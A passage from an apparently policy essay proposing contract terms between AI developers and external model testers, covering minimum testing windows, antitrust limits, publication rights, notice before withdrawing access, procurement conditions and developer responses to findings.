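A minimum testing window could be 20 working days, starting when the testers confirm that their access works. If the developer released the model before the window ended, the testers would publish a one-line statement that they had not finished. Developers worry that a delay would help competitors, so a common window would be easier to accept than separate ones. However, an agreement between competitors about release dates could breach antitrust law. Ball and Frazier mention that Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows some voluntary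 arrangements between companies that antitrust law might otherwise prohibit. They do not propose using Title VII for testing windows, but it might let developers agree on one without new legislation.

Publication rights work best if both sides agree on them before anyone knows the results. The testers could have the right to publish a short summary on a fixed date, stating which version they tested, what access and how much time they had, and their main findings. The developer would see it first and could correct errors or ask for the removal of dangerous details, but could not veto the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar balance for private audits. Twenty-one days, the minimum the EU gives companies to answer preliminary findings in enforcement cases, might be a reasonable upper limit for the developer's review. Developers would also have to commit in advance to submitting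 their models, because Matthews and Postlewaite's argument implies that a duty to publish could otherwise discourage testing.

The same contract could require a developer to give several months' notice before withdrawing access, except in safety emergencies such as Anthropic's pause in July 2026. Governments could give these terms legal force for some developers by making them a condition of public purchasing. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding audit requirements to procurement, particularly for defence and health. A developer with little government business could still refuse the terms.

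These terms would do least to create a duty to act on findings. A developer could promise to answer a serious finding in writing before release, saying what it had changed or why it disagreed, and the testers could publish a summary of the answer. That would make a dangerous finding harder to ignore quietly. But the developer could still release the model after answering, and the testers would have no power to stop it.
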